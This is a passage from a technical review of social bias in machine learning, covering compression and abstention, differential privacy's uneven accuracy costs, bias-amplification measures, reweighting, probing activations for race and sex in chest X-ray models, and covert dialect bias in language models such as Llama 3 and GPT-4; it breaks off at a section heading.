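A lower bias score can also mean that a compressed model answers fewer questions. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) used a test that asks about two people from different groups and offers "unknown" as a third answer. The accompanying text contains the answer to only some of the questions. Of 50 quantised set-ups, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, but 20 of those 26 also chose "unknown" more often when the text did contain the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points and wrongly withheld answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy barely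 changed (from 43.3% to 42.9%). The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. The rate of biased answers changed in the same direction under all five versions of the prompt in only 14 of the 50 set-ups.

These studies mostly measure stereotyped answers, so they do not directly retest the hair-colour experiment. They do support the more cautious reading of it, that we can infer little from a stable average about how compression has affected particular groups.

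### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a trained model, which makes it hard to work out from the model whose records were in the training data. At each step of gradient descent, the usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which is known as clipping, and then adds random noise.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured the effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of every other digit. The table compares accuracy on the 8s with accuracy on the 2s, which the network rarely confuses with 8s.

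| Training method | Accuracy on 8 (500 images) | Accuracy on 2 (about 6,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| With clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

The same data produced a gap of 2 points or 21 points, depending on the training method. Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, but combining them caused the large drop. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on what it could learn from each. Early in ordinary training, the 8s had an average gradient of length 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits, so clipping all gradients to the same maximum length shortened theirs the most. The noise could then obscure what remained. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

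Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in more realistic tasks. When they trained a network to recognise gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. When they classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, accuracy again fell much more on the African-American English tweets. Scarcity was not the only factor, because in a collection of wildlife photographs the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were relatively rare. A group seems most at risk of losing accuracy when its examples are both few and hard to learn.

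### Gaps that remain when the data is balanced

The privacy experiments do not settle the "data problem" dispute, because the groups that lost the most usually had few examples in the data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, removed this imbalance by giving each group the same number of examples.

Their method separates how hard a group is to predict from the effect of sharing a model with another group. They train a separate model on each group and measure the gap in accuracy. Then they train one model on both groups and measure the gap again. The second gap divided by the first is the amplification factor, k. For example, if separate models reach 95% and 85%, and a shared model reaches 94% and 82%, the gap grows from 10 points to 12 and k is 1.2.

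For a controlled test, they built artificial groups from a standard collection of small photographs. One group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, which a network can easily tell apart, and the other of medium-sized mammals and carnivores, which it often confuses. The shared task had two classes, each containing one kind of image from each group. ResNet-18, a widely used network, had a k of 1.19 (±0.12) across 30 such combinations. It eventually classified all the training images in both groups correctly, but the gap remained on new images.

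LeNet, a much simpler network, had a k of 0.84, but the simple models were bad at the whole task, and a model that does badly on everyone tends to have a small gap. Making ResNet-18 wider brought k down almost to 1. Stopping training early gave a worse k, because k peaked at about 1.2 near the beginning and then declined.

The effect also appeared with photographs of people. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces, with equal numbers of images for each race label and the same distribution of ages. The model was less accurate for faces that annotators had labelled black than for most other groups, and in all but one of these comparisons the gap was wider than expected from separate training. For faces labelled white, they report a smaller disparity than expected. Imbalances in group size or age cannot explain these results, but the photographs may differ between groups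 in other, unrecorded ways, such as lighting.

Inspecting the data beforehand would probably not have revealed which group was at risk. Bell and Sagun measured how far apart the average images of two classes were and how accurately ResNet-18 separated those classes. Across pairs of classes, the distance explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The ranking of pairs by difficulty also differed between types of model.

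*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) later supported the main finding but not all the details. It derives formulas for each group's error in a simplified neural network. The formulas confirm that a shared model can widen the error gap between groups of equal size, even if group membership gives no clue to the label. Amplification is especially strong when the number of features is close to the number of examples and the model has many more parameters than either.

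The theory and the earlier experiment disagree about when to stop training. In the theory, a model with more parameters than examples amplifies the gap more the longer it trains, up to a plateau, whereas ResNet-18 was worst early in training. The simplified network used in the theory has no non-linear steps and cannot learn some patterns that real networks learn, so it may miss part of the mechanism. For now, developers can't rely on either early stopping or long training as a general remedy.

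Training one model on both groups can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A model trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to the green digits.

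### How weak clues add up

Gradient descent can also skew predictions when no group is harder to predict than another. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines "bias" as a model predicting an answer more often than it is the correct one. The paper traces part of this bias to weak features, which are only slightly related to the label. An example would be a word that is a little more common in the résumés of successful applicants.

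When examples are limited, gradient descent gives weak features too much influence. The error from one weak feature is small, but if most of them point towards the same answer, the errors add up and push borderline cases towards it. In an artificial dataset with two equally common answers, 1,000 weak features pointed towards one of them, and the trained model predicted that answer about 24 percentage points too often.

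The training method caused much of this skew. Leino and colleagues fitted one type of linear model to similar artificial data in two ways. Gradient descent produced the usual skew, while a different fitting procedure produced little. Using more data and deleting the features with the least influence also reduced the skew. In a network that predicted whether annotators had called a face "attractive", deleting these features cut the over-prediction from 7.7 points to 0.2 and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%.

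Some over-prediction is necessary for a model to be as accurate as possible. If 75% of cases have the answer "yes" and the features reveal very little, then "yes" is the best guess for almost every case. Leino and colleagues calculate that even with a modest amount of information, the most accurate rule would predict "yes" nearly every time. The model then predicts "yes" more often than it occurs in the data, even though nothing has gone wrong in training.

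### Exaggerated associations and how to measure them

The same logic may explain a well-known result on gender. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a model that names the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training images, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new images. A model that recognised the cook's gender in half the images and guessed "woman" in the rest would label about 16.5% of the cooks as men (half of 33%). This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that the model need not have learned anything more extreme than the data contains.

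Zhao and colleagues measured amplification by finding which gender appeared more often with each activity or object in the training data, then subtracting that gender's share in the training data from its share in the predictions. On test images, the average increase was 0.042 for activities and 0.040 for objects in a second collection of photographs. They then adjusted the predictions to keep the gender ratios closer to those in the training data, which reduced the increases to 0.025 and 0.021 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

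*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the measure can mislead. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the measure counts ovens as associated with men. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so ovens appear with women more often than expected by chance. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure therefore recorded a *reduction* in bias. The measure also leaves out negative associations, which can matter when there are more than two groups.

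The measure also does not show which prediction is wrong. The share of men in images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labelled too many people at keyboards as men. It predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, so fixing the keyboard detector would not have corrected the increase.

Much of the reported amplification for objects depended on the model's cut-off between "man" and "woman". The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two percentages matched, measured amplification for objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger reduction than the original correction achieved.

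Their replacement measures each direction separately. To find out whether a person's group A affects the predicted task T, they compute

BiasAmp(A→T) = the average, over all groups a and tasks t, of ±[P(T̂ₜ = 1 | A = a) − P(Tₜ = 1 | A = a)]

where T̂ₜ is the prediction and Tₜ the label. The sign is plus if the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, and minus otherwise. The opposite measure, T→A, applies when a model predicts group membership. If a system has no need to predict gender, removing that function eliminates this second kind of amplification altogether.

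The hiring example shows why it matters which output is measured. Group A's share rose from 45% in the managers' ratings to 80% in the employer's selection, while group B's fell from 30% to 20%. The measure subtracts group B's change, so the amplification is (35 + 10)/2 = 22.5 points. Yet the model had narrowed the gap in its average scores, and the cut-off then widened it in the decisions.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the directional measure to study when amplification occurs. They created two artificial groups by inverting some photographs. Inverting more of one class than the other made inversion a clue to the label. They found no amplification when inversion and label were unrelated, but the models consistently exaggerated the relationship when the two were partly related.

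Amplification depended mainly on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Inversion is very easy to detect, and the networks relied on it heavily early in training, before they had learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the object was the group, the networks at first weakened the association. A third experiment blended a picture that indicated the group with one that indicated the class. Amplification appeared only when the group picture was more visible than the class picture.

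Amplification also depended on model size. Very small networks amplified strongly, probably because they could learn only the easy clue, and very large ones amplified more than medium-sized ones. Weight decay, a common penalty on model complexity, gave the best accuracy at one strength and the lowest amplification at a strength almost three times as high. Developers who tune a model for accuracy alone may therefore choose a setting that exaggerates associations more than necessary.

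Researchers still use and adapt the directional measure. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies it to automated scoring of students who are learning English, and *DPA* (2024) builds another metric on it. None of these metrics measures whether a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification because it reproduces the labels exactly. They consider other measures more suitable for decisions that allocate resources. In the hiring example, a model with zero amplification would favour group A as much as the managers did.

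The same change can also reduce disparity on one measure and increase it on another. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) examines the effect of having a language model reason before it answers. Reasoning widened the gaps between groups in four scenarios, narrowed them in four and left them about the same in one. But when the researchers compared pairs of inputs that differed only in the group, reasoning increased the disparity in all nine scenarios. It created a difference in 3,508 pairs and removed an existing difference in 620.

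### Changing what the objective counts

If an average over all examples neglects small groups, the obvious remedy is to count something else. Let L_g be the average loss in group g. The ordinary objective minimises the sum of the L_g, each multiplied by that group's share of the data. Reweighting replaces the shares with weights that the developer chooses, such as one-half each for two groups. Oversampling has a similar effect, because it shows the model examples from one group more often. Worst-group training goes further and minimises only the largest of the losses:

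minimise, over all functions f, the maximum over groups g of L_g(f)

In the example of 1,000 people, both methods choose the rule that is right about everybody, and its only drawback is that it is more complex. Usually some people end up worse off, as in the example of 600 people. There, the ordinary average selects the function that is worse for the smaller group. Reweighting the groups equally and worst-group training both select the other function, which has an average error rate of 11.7% instead of 22.5% when the two groups count equally. The smaller group has 15 fewer errors and the larger group 18 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one values errors in each group.

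Balanced data may still need reweighting. In the age-estimation experiment, Bell and Sagun made each face labelled black twice as likely to appear in a training batch, although the groups were already the same size. This narrowed the gap with the other groups. The gap narrowed more when they added new images until this group had about 1.6 times as many as the others. In both cases they chose the group because the model did badly on it, so they had to train and test a model before deciding what data to use.

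They also tried penalizing how sharply a network's output responds to small changes in its input, which brought the amplification factor below 1 in the artificial task. That drop could come from gains for the harder group or losses for the easier one, so a developer would need to check both groups' accuracy before adopting the penalty.

Reweighting has less effect when a model can fit every training example. Once the training loss is close to zero in both groups, multiplying it by a larger weight makes little difference, even if one group still has many more errors on new data. Worst-group training has the same problem because it compares only training losses. Regularisation can help, as can checking each group on separate examples, but a small group may have too few examples for a reliable check.

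Worst-group training is also sensitive to bad labels. Suppose a quarter of one group's labels are wrong at random, so that no rule that generalises can have a recorded error rate below 25% for that group. If the group's recorded error rate therefore remains the highest, reducing another group's rate from 20% to 5% does not improve the objective, because the maximum is still 25%. If the labels understate one group's ability, as in the hiring example, giving that group more weight makes the model reproduce the understatement more closely.

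Hooker's objection that developers often lack group labels applies to both methods, so some newer techniques try to infer which examples need more weight. *Grad2Fair* (2026), designed for data about networks of connected people or things, first exaggerates a model's reliance on shortcuts to expose the examples on which they fail. It then gives those examples more weight. With any such technique, a mislabelled example can be hard to distinguish from a member of a neglected group, because both are hard for a model to fit.

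A developer also cannot simply add extra weights to private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the privacy guarantee depends on strictly limiting each example's influence, and that the usual calculation of that limit no longer holds if some examples count more than once. Protecting a small group's privacy can therefore conflict with improving the model's accuracy for that group.

Developers still choose the weights largely by trial and error. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers can measure bias after training and try to reduce it, but have no theory for predicting which change to the data would produce the behaviour they want. They have to train a model, test it separately on each group they can identify, and adjust the weights if the result is unacceptable.

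## What models store internally about groups

Measuring a model's errors for each group can expose a gap but does not explain how the gap arises inside the model. Researchers can also record the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input and check whether they contain information about sex or race. These numbers often do, even when the developer never supplied that information. Determining whether the information affects the model's decisions is much harder.

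### Lists of numbers, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights and passes a new list to the next layer. For an X-ray, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last list before the output may hold about a thousand numbers. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a prediction layer then multiplies each number in the last list by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score for a disease. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they come without labels for what they mean.

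A model's activations for an X-ray are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers. If women's X-rays mostly lie towards one end of some direction and men's towards the other, the activations contain information about sex, even if no single number represents it.

A probe is a small model used to test whether a network's activations contain information about group membership. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed, run it on people whose group is on record, and train the probe to predict the group from the activations alone. If the probe works on new people, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network computes a disease score by adding the two activations in its last hidden layer. One patient has the activations (3, 1)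 and another has (1, 3), so both get a score of 4. If the first activation tends to be larger in group A and the second in group B, a probe can tell the groups apart by subtracting the second from the first, which gives 2 and −2 for these patients, even though the disease score doesn't depend on that difference.

An intervention tests whether the group information affects the output by changing the activations and measuring the result. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second moves a patient towards group A on the probe, but the disease score stays at 4. If the prediction layer gave the first number double weight, the same change would raise the score by 1. The output would then depend on a direction that carries information about group, although that direction might also carry other information.

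### Removing gender from word vectors

Many early language tools stored each word as one fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, computed during training from the words that tend to occur near it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers computed from Google News articles. Words with similar meanings had similar vectors, and differences between vectors captured relationships between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", and a similar result to subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

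Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by taking ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computing the difference within each pair, and extracting the one direction that best summarised all ten differences. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The occupations' positions had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

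They then removed the direction from every word that is not gendered by definition. If w is a word's vector and g the gender direction, both of length 1, the new vector is

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The product w·g is the word's position along the gender direction. The formula subtracts that part and rescales the remainder to length 1. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both.

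Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed a less direct bias, between words that are both supposed to be neutral. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After they removed this direction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the "softball" end of the softball-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was.

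Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this indirect bias survived. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", and used a standard procedure to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words also recovered the original lean of 88.9% of 4,000 others. Another method, which tries during training to confine gender to a single number that developers can then discard, did worse on this test, with the classifier recovering the lean of 96.5% of the words.

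The groupings survive because the other numbers in each vector also separate the words. Suppose each vector has three numbers and the first is the word's position on the gender direction. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "captain" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero and rescaling the vectors to their original length gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither word now leans towards "he" or "she", but if "caregiver" resembles "nurse" and "boss" resembles "captain", the second and third numbers still separate the two groups. In the real vectors, the average occupation's position on the gender direction was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two occupations at that average, removing the direction changes their similarity by about 0.01 or less, so most of the arrangement remains.

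The same thing happens in the hiring example from the section on flawed labels, where deleting the group column left university attendance as a proxy. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from stereotyped cues even if nothing in its input points towards "he" or "she".

The percentages describe the most strongly gendered words and would probably be lower for a random sample. Some of the remaining groupings are also legitimate. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both leaned towards "he", but they would be similar even without gender stereotypes. Removing every such grouping would also remove much of the words' meaning. The experiments did not test a hiring system, so they show that gender information was available to such a system but not how much harm it would do.

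Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because modern language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on the words around it. Researchers still remove directions from these models, including race and gender directions in models that screen résumés, but they can no longer do it by correcting a fixed list of word vectors.

### Race in medical images

A model can pick up information in medical images that specialists do not know is there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays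 and 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans, both from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

Radiologists generally regard guessing a patient's sex, age and race from a chest X-ray as impossible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a probe on a frozen network outperformed three radiologists with more than ten years of experience, who guessed these attributes from 480 X-rays. The radiologists had not practised the task, so the comparison does not show how well a trained person could do.

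Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations, some by trying to predict race without the images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the AUC only to about 0.65. Cutting off the brightest parts of the images, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. The networks could still predict race from images that the researchers had filtered until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

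No single part of the image was essential either. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one of the top three squares still reached 0.87 or 0.88, while one given only the bottom middle square reached 0.60.

One result in the journal version fits less well with the other tests. A network trained on data in which the groups had the same distribution of disease reached only 0.75. Some of the drop could come from having less training data, since balancing often means discarding much of it, but disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggested.

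### Traces of how hospitals take X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the hospitals behind two of their X-ray collections imaged patients of all races in the same way. Later work cast doubt on this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter that identified technical settings, such as the angle of view, as major contributors to race prediction. It also cites a 2023 study that predicted race from how many pixels had each shade of grey, without using the pixels' positions.

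The angle of view can carry information about race because hospitals use some views more often for some groups than for others. In an anteroposterior X-ray, which hospitals often use when a patient is too ill to stand, the beam enters from the front. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that this view made up 75.9% of the frontal X-rays of white patients in its data, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. These differences are so small that using the view alone to tell white patients from Black patients would give an AUC of about 0.535, so the view cannot explain most of the networks' success unless it interacts with other features of the image.

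*RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a classifer had confidently assigned to white or Asian patients, and generated descriptions of how the two sets differed. It attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, but describing the differences does not measure how much each one contributes to the prediction. Gichoya and colleagues had found that prediction stayed strong on images from a single hospital location or a single type of machine. The way hospitals take images therefore explains part of the result, but how large a part is still uncertain.

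What medical imaging models store about groups may vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between the racial groups in the data.

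### Whether a diagnosis uses the information

The networks that reached an AUC above 0.9 had been trained to predict race, but a network trained to detect disease can also store information about race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it and replaced its prediction layer with a probe for race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

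The result depends on the data and the training. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar probe with frontal X-rays only, one image per patient, and random changes to the images during training, and got an AUC of 0.64. They also used far fewer images, so comparing the two studies does not show which change caused the difference.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to incorporate cues about race into their decisions. Glocker and colleagues object that a probe cannot show this. The probe learns its own weights, and a prediction layer can combine the same numbers in a way that ignores race, as in the example with two activations. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a comparison by Glocker's group between the disease models and a network trained on ordinary photographs. A probe found about as much information about race in both, so the disease models had probably not learned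 to extract it to make diagnoses.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether networks use the patient characteristics they encode. They removed the average difference between patient groups, such as Black and white patients, from the activations of six networks. Then they measured how much this worsened detection of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

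| Characteristic | AUC of the probe before removal | Average loss of AUC in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The probe recovered sex and race better than heart failure, but removing heart failure did at least ten times as much damage. The damage depended on how closely a characteristic was related to the findings.

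The small loss shows that detection barely needed the average racial difference, but the original prediction layer may still have used it. Kim and colleagues retrained that layer after each removal, so the new layer could compensate by giving other features more weight. The removal was also incomplete because, as with the word vectors, removing one simple difference left the information in the rest of the numbers. A more flexible probe recovered race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91 and sex with an AUC of 0.97.

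An alternative, used in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, is to train several versions of a model that store different amounts of information about a group and check whether unfairness rises and falls with that amount. If the gap between groups does not change, the stored information is unlikely to be its cause.

### What this means for patients

The main worry is underdiagnosis, where a model falsely declares a patient healthy, because that patient may then go without treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that underdiagnosis was more common among Black, Hispanic, female and younger patients, and among those insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes.

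Such a gap can arise even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. Suppose two groups have the same pattern of scores, except that every score in one group is 0.1 lower. The model still ranks patients equally well within each group, but with a single cut-off for everyone, it will miss more sick patients in the lower-scoring group and raise more false alarms in the other.

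Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a pattern of this kind in 117 chest X-ray models. They compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in how well it ranked patients, but many had one in false alarms. In one hospital, the difference in false alarms was significant in 107 models, and the group with the most typically had 12 more per 100 images free of the finding in question than the group with the fewest. In the other hospital, the difference was significant in 54 models and the typical gap was 6 per 100.

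Racial differences in ranking may still exist. In the first hospital, a difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. The observed gap between the best and worst group was 0.060, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.046. Chance could also explain much of the average racial gap in AUC of 0.069 that Kim and colleagues report in data from the same hospital.

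The pattern of false alarms hardly depended on how the network had learned its features. Lotfinia and colleagues found it in networks trained on racially balanced data and even in one with random weights except for a final prediction layer fitted to X-rays. They suggest that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Hospitals may not need to use race to adjust cut-offs, since Lotter reduced underdiagnosis with separate cut-offs for different X-ray views, which are a property of the image.

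Removing information about race is a less dependable remedy. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports that discouraging models from using demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps between groups on data like the training data without hurting performance, but the corrected models were not consistently fair on data from other hospitals. In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, cropping X-rays to the lungs reduced the probe's AUC for race at a second hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and narrowed the racial gap in diagnosis there from 0.078 to 0.068. At the original hospital, the gap grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that storing group membership is not in itself unfair and can even help a model avoid biases in how people have defined patient categories.

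### Llama 3 and the words "black" and "white"

In language models, post-training can change both the answers and the activations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this in Meta's Llama 3 models, using 9,232 prompts they wrote about stereotypes that link Black people with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

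The study compared the 70-billion-weight version of the model before and after post-training. An unbiased model would agree with none of the explicit statements and match "black" with the negative word in half of the implicit prompts.

| Prompts | Before post-training | After post-training | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

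Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit associations more consistent. The percentages do not measure how strong each association was, because Sun and colleagues had the model give its single most likely answer every time. A slight preference that always pointed the same way would count as 100%.

The implicit prompts never mention people, so the model may be treating "black" and "white" as colours. English has long used "black" for bad things, as in "black mark", and a model could match "black" with "guilty" without associating guilt with Black people. This explains the pairing with weapons less obviously, but two comparisons by Sun and colleagues largely support it. When the prompts stated that the words were colours, the model gave the biased answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When racially distinctive names, such as DeShawn and Jake, replaced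 the words, the figure fell to 38.5%. Because this is below 50%, the model matched the negative words with the typically white names more often.

The researchers used a technique called activation patching to examine the activations of a smaller version of Llama 3, with 8 billion weights. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt, inserted them into a prompt that asked whether a placeholder referred to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The score below is the change for "colour" minus the change for "race", so a positive number means that the activations shifted the model's answer towards "colour".

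| Source of the activations | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in implicit prompts | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| The same prompts with colour stated | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Racially distinctive names | −0.04 | −0.35 |

Before post-training, the model's activations for "black" and "white" represented race and colour about equally. Afterwards, they represented colour unless the prompt contained names. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training suppresses biased answers only when the model represents a prompt as being about race, so "black" and "white" on their own do not trigger the suppression.

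Patching shows what the activations contain, but not whether that content affects the model's answers. To test this, the researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. The rate of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitutions in the early layers reduced bias most, and those after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect. The way the model represents these words therefore influences its answers. It is unclear why the rate stayed above 50%. The substitution may have been incomplete, or the model may also associate the racial sense of the words with negative things.

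Further training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race lowered the rate again, to 42.4%. But the sample answers also discussed racial disparities, so the model may have learned what kind of answer to give as well as how to interpret the words.

One weakness of the proposed mechanism is that the researchers looked for the cause in a model that lacked half of the pattern they wanted to explain. After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter version rejected nearly all the explicit stereotypes, but the 8-billion-parameter version they studied still agreed with 61.1% of them. Representing race was evidently not enough to suppress biased answers in the smaller model, and the experiments do not show whether the larger one works as proposed.

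Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its cause. By that definition, the colour objection does not refute their result, since a reader who sees "black" matched with "guilty" may well take it as a slur, which would be a representational harm. The result is much weaker evidence that the model would treat Black people worse in a decision, particularly since the names produced the opposite tendency. Testing for covert racial bias requires a cue that suggests race without naming a colour, such as dialect.

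## Testing language models with the same message in two dialects

A person's dialect can suggest their race without anyone mentioning it. Researchers can therefore use dialect in a matched-input test, where they give a system two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership and compare the outputs. They call bias overt if it appears when a prompt names a group, and covert if it appears when the prompt only implies one. Because the test compares only outputs, outsiders can also run it on commercial models whose activations they cannot see.

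### From recorded voices to probabilities

Since about 1960, sociolinguists have studied attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, in some studies by the same speaker, and rate each voice on various traits. In American studies, listeners recognised speakers of African American English as Black more often than chance and attached racial stereotypes to them. African American English has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" to mark a habit in "he be working".

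Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each adjective on a list as the next word. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Its counterpart in Standardized American English (standard English for short) begins "I am so happy". For each adjective x, they computed

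q(x) = the average, over all pairs, of log [P(x | African American English version) / P(x | standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the first version and 0.2% after the second, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets paired with translations into the standard dialect, which isolate the effect of dialect. They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which are closer to real use because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. They tested 12 models: several sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers.

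### Stereotypes from 1933

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans chose from a list the five words they thought best described an ethnic group. In 1933, the top choices for African Americans were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". Hofmann and colleagues measured how highly each model ranked the human choices, on a scale where random rankings average 0.16 and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 choices and 0.23 against those from 2012. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 also scored highest against the 1933 choices and lowest against those from 2012.

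The researchers left GPT-4 out of the comparison because OpenAI's interface did not reveal enough probabilities. They could still identify the five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with African American English: "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

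Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. But the people in those experiments judged a named group, while the models assigned traits to the writers of particular tweets. A closer comparison would show people the same tweets. In one covert test that the researchers cite, people also judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. The ranking also reflects ratios, so "lazy" can top the list even if the model gives it a low probability for every writer.

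### Jobs and verdicts

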